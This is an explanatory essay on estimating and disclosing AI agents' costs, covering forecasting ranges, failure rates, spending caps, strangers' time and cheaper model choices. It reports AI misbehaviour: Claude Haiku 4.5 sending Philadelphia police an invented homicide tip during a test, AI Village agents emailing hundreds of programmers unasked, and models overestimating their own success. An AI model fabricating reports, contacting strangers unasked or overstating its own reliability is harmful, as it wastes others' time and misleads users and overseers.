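Reference class forecasting corrects for this by starting from the outcomes of comparable past projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer, developed the method for public works. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), which he wrote with Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, examined 258 transport projects. About nine in ten cost more than estimated. On average, costs exceeded estimates by 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, 20% for roads and 28% overall.

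Flyvbjerg later used such records to work out, for the UK Department for Transport, how much planners should add to their cost estimates. A rail planner who accepts an even chance of an overrun adds 40%, and one who accepts only a one-in-five chance adds 57%.

Flyvbjerg and his co-authors argued that many of the low estimates were deliberate, because projects that look cheap win approval. A surcharge based on past records corrects both honest and dishonest underestimates. This is useful for AI agents because a company that sells tokens also has a reason to prefer low estimates. Forecasters who know about the surcharge could lower their estimates further to offset it, though this would eventually show up in new records.

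An agent that handles dozens of similar support tickets a week and logs the cost of each can reasonably compare a new ticket with past ones. The usual objection to such comparisons is that every project is unique, which has some force for a tunnel under a particular city but much less for the agent's tickets.

### Building a range from past runs

Suppose an agent has completed 20 similar jobs at these costs in dollars, sorted from lowest to highest:

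2.10, 2.40, 2.80, 3.10, 3.30, 3.60, 3.90, 4.20, 4.40, 4.70, 5.00, 5.40, 5.80, 6.20, 6.70, 7.30, 8.20, 9.60, 12.40, 18.90

The second-lowest and second-highest of the 20 costs, $2.40 and $12.40, are close to the 10th and 90th percentiles. The next cost could fall in any of 21 places: below the lowest, above the highest, or in one of the 19 gaps between neighbouring costs. If the next job is of the same kind as the others, each place is equally likely. Seventeen of them lie between $2.40 and $12.40, so the chance that the next cost falls in that range is 17/21, or 81%. The chance that it exceeds $12.40 is 2/21, a little under 10%.

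The agent can then tell the user that the job will probably cost between $2.40 and $12.40, a range that covers about four jobs in five. The calculation doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution, which matters because token costs are lopsided. Here the mean is $6.00 and the median is $4.85. A 95% range would need at least 39 records, and with exactly 39 it would run from the lowest cost to the highest.

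The hard part is deciding which past jobs are similar. They have to use the same model, given the gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2, and the same effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons. In Smékal's 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five coding tasks, the average cost rose from $0.117 at low effort to $0.561 at maximum. Cost also depends on how the user describes the job. Cutting a full specification to a short statement of what the user wants raised the cost by 13% on one task and 115% on another.

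Each extra condition used to select records of past jobs makes them more relevant but leaves fewer of them. Twenty recent jobs with the same model and effort setting are probably a better basis for a forecast than 500 from last year's model. Storing token counts as well as dollars lets the agent recalculate old costs when the provider changes its prices.

An agent with no suitable records can create some by doing trial runs. Smékal predicted the cost of each of the five tasks from the other four, under 32 combinations of description and effort. The median error was 161%. One trial run at low effort, costing $0.11, reduced the error to 36%, and ten runs, costing $1.13, reduced it to 25%. After one trial run, a budget had to be 1.9 times the forecast to cover the cost in 90% of settings.

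A trial run is less useful for a one-off job than these figures suggest. Kimi K3 solved four of the five tasks in at least 98% of its runs, so the trial had usually finished the job already. The method suits batches better. An agent with 300 similar files to process can do five, report what they cost, and ask the user whether to continue with the other 295.

The agent can also use records of past jobs to correct its own forecast, as Flyvbjerg's surcharges correct a planner's. For each job, it divides the actual cost by the predicted cost. If that ratio fell between 0.6 and 3.1 in about four jobs out of five, a new forecast of $5 becomes a range of $3.00 to $15.50. The range still reflects what the agent learned by inspecting the task, but its width comes from past jobs.

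### Checking the range

An 80% cost range should contain the actual cost of about 80% of jobs that weren't used to build it. The simplest check is to build the range from 20 older jobs and count how many of the next 20 fall inside it. All runs of the same task must go in the same group, which is how Ouyang and colleagues split their data. Otherwise the check partly measures how well the agent predicts a task already in its records.

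Twenty jobs are enough to reveal only large errors in an agent's ranges. If the true coverage is 80%, anywhere from 13 to 19 hits out of 20 would be unremarkable. An agent whose 90% ranges held only 52.7% of the time would get about 10 or 11 hits instead of 18, which would be noticeable. Luck also affects the range itself, because it depends on which 20 records the agent happened to collect. The 81% figure is an average over all the possible sets, and the coverage of any one range could easily be as low as 65% or as high as 93%. "About four in five" is therefore a better description than "81%", which would suggest too much precision.

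Runs stopped early are a more serious problem. A job that hit a $10 cap might have cost $11 or $60, so the agent should record it as "at least $10". Leaving such jobs out would remove the expensive cases and make the range too low. Smékal at first stopped runs after 60 turns, then repeated the 112 affected runs with a limit of 120, and 108 of them finished successfully, so most had needed more turns. With 20 records, the upper figure is the second-highest cost, so one stopped run does little harm if it was already among the two most expensive. With several stopped runs, the upper figure may be unknown.

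Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026), in *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, present a method called PROBE for this situation. It builds on a known rule that adjusts an upper bound after every job:

*τ*(new) = *τ*(old) + *η* × (*α* − *e*)

Here *τ* is the share of jobs that the forecasting model expects to exceed the bound, *α* is the target share, *η* sets the speed of adjustment, and *e* is 1 if the job exceeded the bound and 0 if it didn't. With *α* at 10%, a job that exceeds the bound lowers *τ* by 0.9*η*, which raises the bound, and a job that doesn't raises *τ* by 0.1*η*. The adjustments balance when one job in ten exceeds the bound.

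An organisation can learn about stopped jobs by continuing a random sample of them in an isolated test environment. If it continues one in four, each miss it finds counts as four. Lotan and colleagues add a correction that keeps the bounds from becoming needlessly high. On software and document-search tasks, uncorrected forecasts fell short of the 90% target, while PROBE came close to it.

The guarantee applies to the average over many jobs. A bound that holds for 98% of easy jobs and 66% of hard ones meets a 90% target if three-quarters of the jobs are easy, but would mislead users with hard ones. PROBE also counts steps instead of dollars, and nobody can continue a real purchase in a test environment to see what it would have cost. Agents can also narrow the range during the task. *BAGEN* (2026) tests this by having them re-estimate after each step.

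### The chance of failure and the cost of a finished result

The 20 jobs cost $6.00 on average. Suppose 14 of them succeeded, a success rate of 70%. If the agent retries after each failure and every attempt has the same chance, the user pays for 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + … attempts on average, which adds up to 1/0.7, or 1.43. In general, with a mean cost of *C* per attempt and a chance of success *p*,

expected cost of a finished result = *C*/*p*.

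Here that is $6/0.7, or $8.57. A user who hears only "$6" would underestimate the price of what they want by 30%.

The formula still works if failures cost more than successes, provided that *C* is the mean over both. Suppose successful runs cost $4.50 and failed ones $9.50, which also gives a mean of $6.00. An agent that averaged only its successes would report $4.50/0.7, or $6.43, which is a quarter too low. *C* should also include the user's time. If checking each attempt takes ten minutes at $30 an hour, the cost of a finished result rises to $11/0.7, or $15.71.

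The agent should take *p* from its records, because agents estimate their own chances of success poorly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models estimate the chance of success on 100 difficult coding tasks. The table shows their average estimates after reviewing the finished work, and what each success rate would imply for a job costing $6 per attempt.

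| Model | Estimated success | Actual success | Cost per result, estimated | Cost per result, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | $8.22 | $17.14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | $7.79 | $27.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | $9.84 | $22.22 |

A disclosure needs an estimate made before the work starts. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate of its chance of success at that point was 99%, which would put the expected cost of a successful result at $6.06. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 were less overconfident before the work than after it, but still too optimistic. Their estimates were also only slightly better than guessing at distinguishing tasks that would succeed from tasks that would fail. Given one of each, GPT-5.2-Codex gave the higher estimate to the task that succeeded 62% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 did so 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

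A second prediction from another model may not help much. In 87% of cases, all three models made the same prediction before the work started about whether the attempt would succeed, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may predict their own success better, but counting past successes takes little effort and doesn't depend on that ability.

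Twenty jobs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With 14 successes, the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%, so a finished result would cost between about $7 and $12.50. The agent could fairly tell the user that the job will cost roughly $9, if it can be done at all.

Retries may not be independent. Suppose the agent can always do 70% of jobs and can never do the other 30%. With up to three attempts per job at $6 per attempt, it spends $6 on each feasible job and $18 on each impossible one. That averages $9.60 per job, or $13.71 per finished job, since only 70% are finished. If each attempt had an independent 70% chance of success, up to three attempts would finish 97% of jobs at $8.57 per finished job.

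Coding agents probably fall between these cases. If eight models each failed independently on 40% of tasks, all eight would fail on fewer than one task in 1,000. In Bai and colleagues' tests, all eight failed on 100 of 500 tasks, so some tasks were beyond all of them. One failure is therefore evidence that the next attempt will fail too, and the agent should track the success rate of second attempts separately. If that rate is 20% and a second attempt costs $6, the average cost per success is $30, and the user may prefer to stop.

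A seller could take over this risk by charging only for finished results. In the first example, it would have to charge more than $8.57, and it would need a good forecast to know how much more. Jiaxin Pei, one of Bai's co-authors, told Smith that the "fundamental bottleneck" for such pricing is that agents can't predict their costs.

### Non-refundable purchases

The same arithmetic applies to a purchase that may go unused. Suppose a non-refundable fare costs $400, a refundable one costs $460, and there is an 80% chance that the user will travel. The non-refundable fare then costs an average of $400/0.8, or $500, per trip taken. The refundable fare costs $460 per trip taken, because the user gets the money back when a trip falls through. The non-refundable fare is the better buy only if the chance of travelling is above 400/460, or about 87%.

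The agent can't get that 80% from its records. A coding job fails because of the agent or the task, but a ticket usually goes to waste because the user's plans change, and the user knows more about those plans than the agent does. The agent should therefore state the condition and let the user judge whether it holds, for instance by saying, "The cheaper fare is worth it if you are at least 87% sure you'll go."

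When a plan needs several purchases to succeed, the risks accumulate. If a trip needs three bookings and each has an independent 95% chance of being available at the expected price, the chance that all three work out is 0.95³, or 86%. In the other 14% of cases, the user could end up with a flight but no hotel room. The amount at risk is the money already spent that can't be refunded, which depends on the order of booking. An agent that reserves the refundable room before it buys the $400 flight risks much less than one that buys the flight first.

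### Large bills that an average hides

A cost range that covers the middle 80% of jobs leaves out the most expensive 10%, and an average can hide them too. Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 information technology projects in *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think* (2011). The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran by 200% on average. Those projects account for more than the entire 27%, so the others must have come in slightly under budget on average.

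Agents can show an even sharper split. Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, ran a small open model 544 times on programs with bugs. Without a budget, it used an average of 10,088 tokens per run and solved 73.5% of the tasks, which comes to 13,720 tokens per solved task. But a quarter of the runs continued until they hit a safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and these accounted for nearly all of the tokens used and nearly all of the failures. The other runs mostly succeeded and used few tokens, so hardly any run came close to the average.

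A cap of about 1,500 tokens cut the average to 630 tokens per run and the number of tokens used per solved task to 1,179, less than a tenth of the original figure. It also lowered the share of tasks solved to 53.5%. The cap would suit someone with thousands of optional fixes to make, but not someone who needs a particular program to work.

The most damaging bills are often too rare to appear in 20 records. Suppose 99% of runs cost $6 and 1% get stuck in a loop and cost $5,000. The mean is about $56, but there is an 82% chance that 20 past runs include no such loop, in which case the agent would confidently report a cost of $6. Even after 300 runs without a loop, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, so past runs alone can rarely rule out a very large bill.

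The agent can instead estimate the worst case by multiplying its maximum spending rate by the time until something stops it. An agent that can make 20 paid calls a minute at $3 each, for a user who will not look for eight hours, could spend $28,800. The ledger agent's $50,000 and the DN42 user's $6,531.30 both came from actions that an agent could repeat while nobody was watching, and this estimate could have shown either risk on the first day.

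A spending cap changes the calculation more than a better forecast would. With a $30 limit on each run, the 1% of runs that loop cost $30 instead of $5,000, and the mean cost per run falls from $56 to $6.24. The limit has to use the provider's live meter or a count of calls, not day-old billing data. If no such limit exists, the user should see the possible $28,800 cost next to the $6 cost of a normal run, even though the higher cost almost certainly won't happen.

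## Counting the time of people outside the agreement

A spending limit protects only the person whose money the agent spends. Suppose an agent emails 200 strangers with a question from its user. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million output tokens, writing 200 emails of 200 tokens each costs $0.40. If every recipient takes three minutes to read the email and decide what to do, the emails take ten hours of other people's time. The user doesn't pay for those hours, and providers don't measure them.

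A user's approval also means less when the agent will take up other people's time. Unlike a user who approves a $600 hotel booking and pays for it, a user who approves the 200 emails is committing the time of other people who haven't agreed to give it.

The threshold rule leaves out the strangers' time because *L* is the user's own loss, which is close to zero. A developer can add that time to *L*. At $30 an hour, ten hours come to $300, so a $0.17 question is worth asking unless the chance of an objection is below about 1 in 1,800. But asking helps the strangers only when the user changes their mind. If one user in 20 would call off the emails on hearing about the ten hours, asking reduces the strangers' average loss from ten hours to nine and a half.

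### Estimating the hours

A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

hours = people contacted × minutes each × chance that they must act ÷ 60

Everyone who opens an email spends time on it, so the chance of reading is 100%. Replies need separate lines because they take longer and fewer people send them. The figures below for replying and forwarding are illustrative.

| What recipients do | People | Minutes each | Chance | Hours |
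|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the email and decide | 200 | 3 | 100% | 10 |
| Look up an answer and reply | 200 | 15 | 20% | 10 |
| Forward it to a colleague, who reads it | 200 | 3 | 10% | 1 |

The agent knows the number of emails but has to guess the rest. It can improve the guess by sending 20 emails first and counting the replies, although it will never see how long people spent reading. A rough figure is enough for most decisions. If reading takes one to five minutes, the first line becomes 3 to 17 hours, which is far more than most users would expect from a $0.40 job.

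A single message can take up many people's time. One post to a mailing list with 2,000 subscribers takes more than eight hours of their combined time if each spends 15 seconds on it.

The time people spend answering enquiries counts even when they invite them. A person looking for a room might ask three hotels for a quote, but an agent can easily ask 40. If each quote takes ten minutes, the hotels spend almost seven hours in total, and 39 of them get no booking. Hotels want enquiries, so no single message is improper, but sending so many wastes their staff's time.

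The agent can convert the hours into money if the user finds that easier to compare. At $30 an hour, the 21 hours in the table come to $630. The agent should still give the hours first, because many of the people affected are volunteers who earn no wage for this work, and pricing time by income would make taking up poorer people's time look less costly.

### Bug reports to curl

The best-documented case of AI-generated work for strangers comes from curl, a free data-transfer program maintained by a small team. The project used to pay rewards (bug bounties) for reports of security flaws. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that each report occupied three or four people on the security team, often for 30 minutes each and sometimes for up to three hours. Only about 5% of that year's reports had described a real vulnerability.

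Even if each person spends only 30 minutes on a report, 3.5 people spend 1.75 hours on it. With one report in 20 correct, the team spends 35 hours for every real vulnerability it learns about. In January 2026, seven reports arrived within sixteen hours, bringing the year's total to 20, according to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions forced an open source project*. At that rate, those seven took about 12 hours of the team's time. Stenberg announced that curl would stop paying bounties at the end of the month.

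Ending the bounty makes sense given what senders stood to gain. Suppose a report costs $0.50 to generate and has a 1% chance of earning $500. The sender makes $4.50 on average, and the team loses nearly two hours. Without the bounty, the sender loses $0.50. But people who find real flaws also lose their reward.

AI use alone is a poor test of whether a report wastes time. Stenberg knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections, according to a news item excerpted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. An agent can make a good report much more likely by reproducing the flaw before sending anything. That might add a few dollars to the internal budget, but a user who sees "$3 more to test this first, or about two hours of volunteers' time to find out" can choose sensibly.

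### Thank-you emails from AI Village

AI Village is a public experiment, run by the non-profit Sage, in which several agents, each with its own computer, pursue open-ended goals. For Christmas Day 2025, Sage gave the agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness". Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, was furious to receive an unsolicited email of thanks from a Claude model. The programmer Simon Willison looked into Pike's complaint and found the goal that Sage had set.

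He was one of many recipients. According to AI Village's own summary, included in It's FOSS's *F\*\*\* You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers, and two more of them, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained. The agents then switched to designing consent-based systems and built an opt-in prototype.

If "hundreds" means 300 and each email took a minute to read, recipients spent five hours in total, since nobody had to reply. By the formula this was a fairly small loss of time, yet it caused more anger than many larger ones, so minutes are an incomplete measure of what recipients lose. Willison argued that thank-you notes from AI systems can't feel meaningful. Sage would not have foreseen that objection from an estimate of hours, but might well have from a plain description of the plan ("email about 300 programmers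 who have not asked to hear from us").

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the tip. The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. It also wrote a request for the police to get in touch but left the contact fields empty.

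Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. These rules still allowed it to submit other forms, which someone may have to spend time reading.

The police lost little time on the tip itself. It was marked as spam and never forwarded, and they found it in the website's records after Anthropic told them about it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Most of the time they lost probably went to the aftermath, including searching those records and meeting with Anthropic. A detective who had received the tip could easily have spent hours on it, with nobody to call back.

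Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police, who say they heard about it on 7 October (Anthropic says 8 October), called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, describes the cases the company had found, including this one, as having had minimal real-world impact. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

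"Minimal" is fair for this tip, but Anthropic was lucky that it was labeled as spam. The delay matters because an agent's work can keep taking up other people's time after the agent has finished. An investigator may spend weeks on a false lead, whereas reading a retraction the next morning would take a minute. Whoever runs an agent should therefore record whom it contacts and correct false messages as soon as they discover them.

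### Time estimates on US federal forms

The US government has estimated for decades how much of other people's time its questions will take. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency that wants to ask ten or more people the same questions must generally estimate how long they will need to answer, invite public comment and get approval from the Office of Management and Budget. The form then shows the estimate, usually as average minutes per response, and a control number confirming the approval. The government generally can't penalise people for ignoring a form that lacks a valid number.

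The calculation, much like the one for the 200 emails, multiplies the number of respondents by the number of responses each must give and the hours each response takes. The law's definition of burden is useful for AI agents because it includes reading the instructions and searching for records as well as filling in the answers. An agent that counted only the time to type a reply would leave out most of the work it asks people to do.

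Nobody knows precisely how accurate the federal estimates are, largely because few agencies measure the time people actually take. The Government Accountability Office's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018) found that three departments and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) generally relied on existing data, such as historical figures, though the IRS reported gathering original data. Public comment could correct bad estimates, but only 6 of 200 requests in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, mentioned burden hours, according to Nextgov's *The Government's Paperwork Problem is Undermining Public Trust* (2018).

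The totals have the same weakness. GAO's *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2005) covers a year in which agencies' efforts supposedly cut the burden by 97 million hours, or 1.2%. GAO called the estimates the best indicators available, but too inaccurate to make the significance of such small changes clear. A total can also change without anyone filling in more or fewer forms. The Congressional Research Service (2024) lists new estimates and lapsed approvals among the reasons for changes.

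Publishing the hours also did little to reduce them. Agencies' information officers are supposed to check each request, but *Reviews do little to reduce paperwork burden, GAO finds* (Government Executive, 2006) reports that in GAO's case studies at four agencies, these reviews were generally "pro forma" and did not reduce the burden. When Congress revised the law in 1995, it set a target of cutting the government-wide total by 40% over about six years, but the total rose. The officials who impose and review the burden have little to lose if the public spends another hour on a form, and an AI agent's user is in much the same position when the agent takes up other people's time.

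The federal estimates show that an organisation can put a rough time figure on almost any request. AI agents could produce better estimates than most federal agencies do, for instance by asking recipients how long a reply took. Asking ten or twenty of them would be enough, and a larger survey would take up more people's time.

### Expected duration in research consent

US rules on research with human subjects give people more control than they have with a tax form, where they learn how long it should take but have to complete it anyway. Under 45 CFR 46.116, the federal rule on informed consent, researchers must normally tell people the purpose of a study and how long they can expect to take part before it starts. They must also explain that taking part is voluntary, that refusing carries no penalty and that participants can stop at any time.

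Mirta Galesic and Michael Bosnjak told people invited to a web survey that it would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes, and fewer started it when the stated time was longer (*Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality in a Web Survey*, 2009). This gives anyone asking for people's time a reason to understate how much they need, so an agent should base its estimate on records where it can.

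The research rules may not cover questions about an organisation's practices, because they define a human subject partly as a living person about whom the researcher gathers information. In 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University emailed website operators under invented names to ask how they handled requests under privacy laws. Some recipients took the emails for legal threats and consulted lawyers. Princeton's ethics board had decided beforehand that the study was not human-subjects research, so the operators never had the chance to refuse. The lead researcher later apologised. The same gap in the rules would apply to an agent asking 200 companies about their refund policies.

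### What an agent owes the people it contacts

Telling users how many hours a plan will take from other people is worthwhile, because many won't have thought about it and some will choose a smaller plan. Users may also have selfish reasons to care, since a worthless report can harm them too. The curl project, for example, threatens to ban and publicly ridicule people who waste its time. But disclosure doesn't protect strangers whose time the user is happy to spend, and agents make that time very easy to take.

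The agent should therefore also identify itself. In a good first message, it would say that it is an AI, name the person or organisation it acts for, make the request, estimate the time needed, and tell the recipient that they may ignore the message. If this let people decide whether to respond in 30 seconds instead of three minutes, reading the 200 emails would take under two hours in total instead of ten. If the user has good reasons for privacy, such as when asking about a medical service, the agent could leave out the name but still disclose that it is an AI.

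Telling recipients that an email comes from an AI does little on its own to protect their time. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) published an email from an agent that said in its first sentence that it was an AI. Its task was to turn $4.75 into $10 within 24 hours, and one of its rules was never to claim to be human. Schneier still had to read the email. If four recipients each spent three minutes on such an email, at $30 an hour they would lose $6 of time in total, more than the $5.25 the agent was trying to make.

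Relying on senders to be honest also failed at curl. Stenberg added a field to the submission form requiring reporters to declare any use of AI. By his account, it worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting they had used AI. Developers can do better by making the agent identify itself, ideally with a label that a mail filter can read, so that people who don't want messages from agents never have to open them.

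A limit on volume works even when the user doesn't care and the recipient can't tell who is writing. The agent could have an allowance of, say, one hour of strangers' time per task, enough for 20 short emails, and ask the user before exceeding it. The developer should also set a higher limit that the user can't raise, since the user isn't the one losing the time. Follow-up messages should count toward both limits.

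Limits on each agent can't protect a popular recipient. If 1,000 users each have an agent send one email to the same maintainer, the maintainer loses 50 hours even though every agent stayed within its allowance. Only the recipient or the platform that carries the messages can see the total. In *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (2006), Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed that the sender put down a deposit, which the recipient may keep if the message wasn't worth reading. With a $1.50 deposit, the 200 emails would put $300 of the user's money at risk, so the cost range would reflect the strangers' time. One objection is that deposits would also discourage people with little money from sending useful messages, including some good bug reports.

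Prior consent is the strongest protection, but asking for it takes some of the time it is meant to protect. For marketing email, the US CAN-SPAM Act lets a business write first but requires it to stop on request, while EU rules generally require consent before the first message to an individual. For agents, it makes sense to vary the requirement with the size and purpose of the contact. A hotel that publishes an enquiry address has already invited questions about rooms, so an agent needn't get consent before sending one. For bulk messages that nobody invited, the agent should get permission from whoever runs the channel, such as a list's moderator, or use an announcement with a chance to opt out, as DN42's members do.

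Tests and experiments need the strictest rule, because the recipients gain nothing and the developer can nearly always run the test another way. Police use tip lines to ask the public for what they know, and that request can't reasonably cover a model's practice exercise. Developers can test form-filling on copies of websites, or with people who have agreed to take part. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has since moved some of its public evaluations offline, so they no longer involve strangers.

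## Finding cheaper alternatives

An agent can often save people money and time by doing a job another way. But finding and reading about alternatives also takes time, and the search may use money too.

### When an alternative is worth showing

An alternative is worth showing if it meets the need the user stated and saves enough to justify the effort of finding it and reading about it. A one-stop flight doesn't qualify if the user asked for a non-stop one. In OpenAI's business trip example, the user never mentioned stops and the assistant assumed a non-stop flight, so a cheaper one-stop flight would qualify. The agent should name the drawbacks next to the saving, as in "$180 less, but it lands four hours later and you can't get a refund".

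The agent has to decide whether to search and then whether to show what it found. Let *s* be the saving after allowing for the drawbacks, *t* the chance that the user takes the option, *r* the cost of reading about it, *f* the chance that a search finds one and *k* the cost of the search. Searching is worthwhile when

*f* × (*t* × *s* − *r*) > *k*.

Once the search is over, *k* is already spent, so the agent should show the option whenever *t* × *s* exceeds *r*.

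Suppose a search for a cheaper option costs $0.40 and succeeds 30% of the time, reading the result takes the user ten seconds ($0.08 at $30 an hour), and half of users accept the option. For a $600 hotel room with a possible saving of $60, the expected gain before the search cost is 0.3 × ($30 − $0.08), or $8.98. This is more than $0.40, so the agent should search. For a $4 database call with a possible saving of $1, the gain is about $0.13, which is less than the search cost, so the agent should make the call without searching.

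In *The Economics of Information* (1961), the economist George Stigler worked out how many sellers a buyer should ask for a price. If prices are spread evenly over a range of $100, the cheapest of *n* quotes is on average $100/(*n* + 1) above the bottom of the range. The second quote saves $16.67 on average, and the tenth saves $0.91. An agent that pays $0.50 in computation per quote should stop after 13. If each quote also takes ten minutes of a hotel employee's time, worth $5, it should stop after three.

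### Places to look

The agent can start by checking other sellers, comparing total prices that include delivery and fees. For computing work, a smaller model or a slower service may be good enough. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold batch processing at half price to customers who can wait up to 24 hours, which is almost no inconvenience to a user who only needs the results the next day.

Someone may already have done the work, and searching the user's own files and public datasets for it usually costs a few cents. The agent should say how old any material it finds is. Trying the job on a sample first costs little and can show that the full job would fail.

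Finally, the user can drop the task. Only the user knows what the result is worth to them, so the agent should state the cost and the chance of failure clearly enough for the user to weigh them against the result's value. Developers train agents to complete tasks, so an agent may rarely suggest dropping one unless instructed to.

### Why the lowest listed price can mislead

Switching to a model with a lower price per token can raise the bill. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on nine sets of questions, from competition mathematics to programming. They defined listed price as the price of a million input tokens plus a million output tokens. In 55 of 252 comparisons between two models on the same task (21.8%), the model with the lower listed price cost more to run. The table shows five of the eight models.

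| Model | Listed price | Cost of all nine tasks | Cost of 3,000 multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $30.00 | $768 | $74.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | $15.75 | $527 | $35.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $14.00 | $1,169 | $110.47 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $6.00 | $37 | $7.84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $3.50 | $643 | $219.47 |

The main cause is thinking tokens, which a reasoning model writes to work through a problem before it answers. Users don't see them, but providers charge for them at the output rate. Gemini 3 Flash's output costs $3 per million tokens and GPT-5.2's costs $14, so Gemini is cheaper on output only if it writes less than 4.7 times as much. On one lottery problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 wrote 1,023 tokens, which cost about 1.4 cents, and Gemini wrote 12,335, which cost about 3.7 cents. When Chen and colleagues recalculated the costs without thinking tokens, the average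 number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8.

In the most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice questions, partly because Haiku ran without extended thinking. Gemini still cost 6.2 times as much as GPT-5.2, which reasoned at high effort. According to *The Price of Thinking* (2026), the study also used a single reasoning setting per model and analysed cost separately from quality, so some of the cheap runs may have produced worse answers.

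Agents probably make reversals more common. In May 2026, Chen and colleagues revised the study to cover 12 tasks, including agent tasks, and the share of reversals rose to 32%. On the same query, one model could take ten times as many turns as another. Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* reports that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed models, which can cancel out a lower token price.

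A trial on the user's own material would expose most large reversals. On several tasks, the standard deviation of GPT-5.2's cost per question was more than twice the mean. If it is exactly twice, the average over 200 questions has a standard error of 2/√200, or about 14%, of the mean. That is too imprecise to separate two models whose costs differ by 10%, but precise enough to detect a sixfold gap.

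### One data job done three ways

Suppose a company wants to sort 30,000 customer complaints into ten categories, and each complaint costs as much to process as one of those multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.2 would cost $351.50 and Claude Haiku 4.5 $78.40. Someone also has to check 200 of the results, which takes half an hour and costs $15.

The other figures are invented. GPT-5.2 takes five hours and has a 95% chance of being accurate enough. Haiku takes two hours and has a 60% chance. GPT-5.2 succeeds in every case where Haiku would. The agent could also try Haiku on 200 complaints, have the user check the results, and then either let Haiku finish or give the whole job to GPT-5.2.

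| Plan | Average total cost | Average time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 on everything | $366.50 | 5.5 hours | 95% |
| Haiku on everything | $93.40 | 2.5 hours | 60% |
| Trial with Haiku, then choose | $208.85 | 3.9 hours | 95% |

The trial is the best plan for most users who need the result. It is as likely to succeed as GPT-5.2 alone and costs 43% less on average. Using Haiku for everything has the lowest cost per successful result, at $156 (cost divided by the chance of success), but running Haiku again won't help if it can't sort these complaints accurately.

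The $208.85 is an average. The trial plan costs $93.40 if Haiku passes and $382.02 if it doesn't, and a good disclosure would give both figures and the probability of each. A user with a firm limit of $370 might reasonably choose GPT-5.2 from the start.

The example also shows why the agent should ask what the result is for. If the company only wants to know roughly how common each type of complaint is, 200 randomly chosen complaints would give each category's share to within about seven percentage points. The job would then end after the trial, at a cost of $15.52.

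An agent that chose by listed price would have picked Gemini 3 Flash and spent almost $2,200. A trial on 200 complaints would have cost $14.63 with Gemini and $0.52 with Haiku, which would have revealed the mistake even without any checking.

### Tests of whether agents find cheap options

Agents can find the cheapest option when there are few choices and they can see the prices, but they become unreliable as the number of combinations grows. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models travel-planning tasks of five to eight steps. The agent could pay for a separate tool for each step or for a bundle that covered several steps, priced slightly above or below the total for the separate tools. If there is a bundle for every run of two or more consecutive steps except the whole task, there are 15 ways to complete five steps and 127 ways to complete eight.

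| Model | Cheapest route found, five steps | Cheapest route found, eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95.5% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33.6% | 6.3% |
| Simple rule (lowest average cost at each step) | 10.8% | 3.4% |

These figures count a route only if it exactly matches the cheapest one, so a slightly more expensive route scores the same as a far more expensive one. On the eight-step tasks, most of GPT-5's excess cost came from runs with repeated or unnecessary calls. Excluding those runs lowers its average excess from 0.311 to 0.029 on the benchmark's scale. Developers can catch many such calls with ordinary software that compares each call with earlier ones.

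Price changes during a task were harder to handle. When Qian and colleagues changed tool costs partway through without announcing it, GPT-5 found the cheapest route in only 34.9% of cases in the hardest setting. An agent should therefore check prices again just before the commitment point. It also makes sense for the agent to compare routes with a short program, since a standard shortest-path algorithm would solve any of these tasks almost instantly.

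Showing agents their budget also seems to help. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) introduced a tracker that continuously shows web search agents their remaining budget, and the agents got better results for what they spent.

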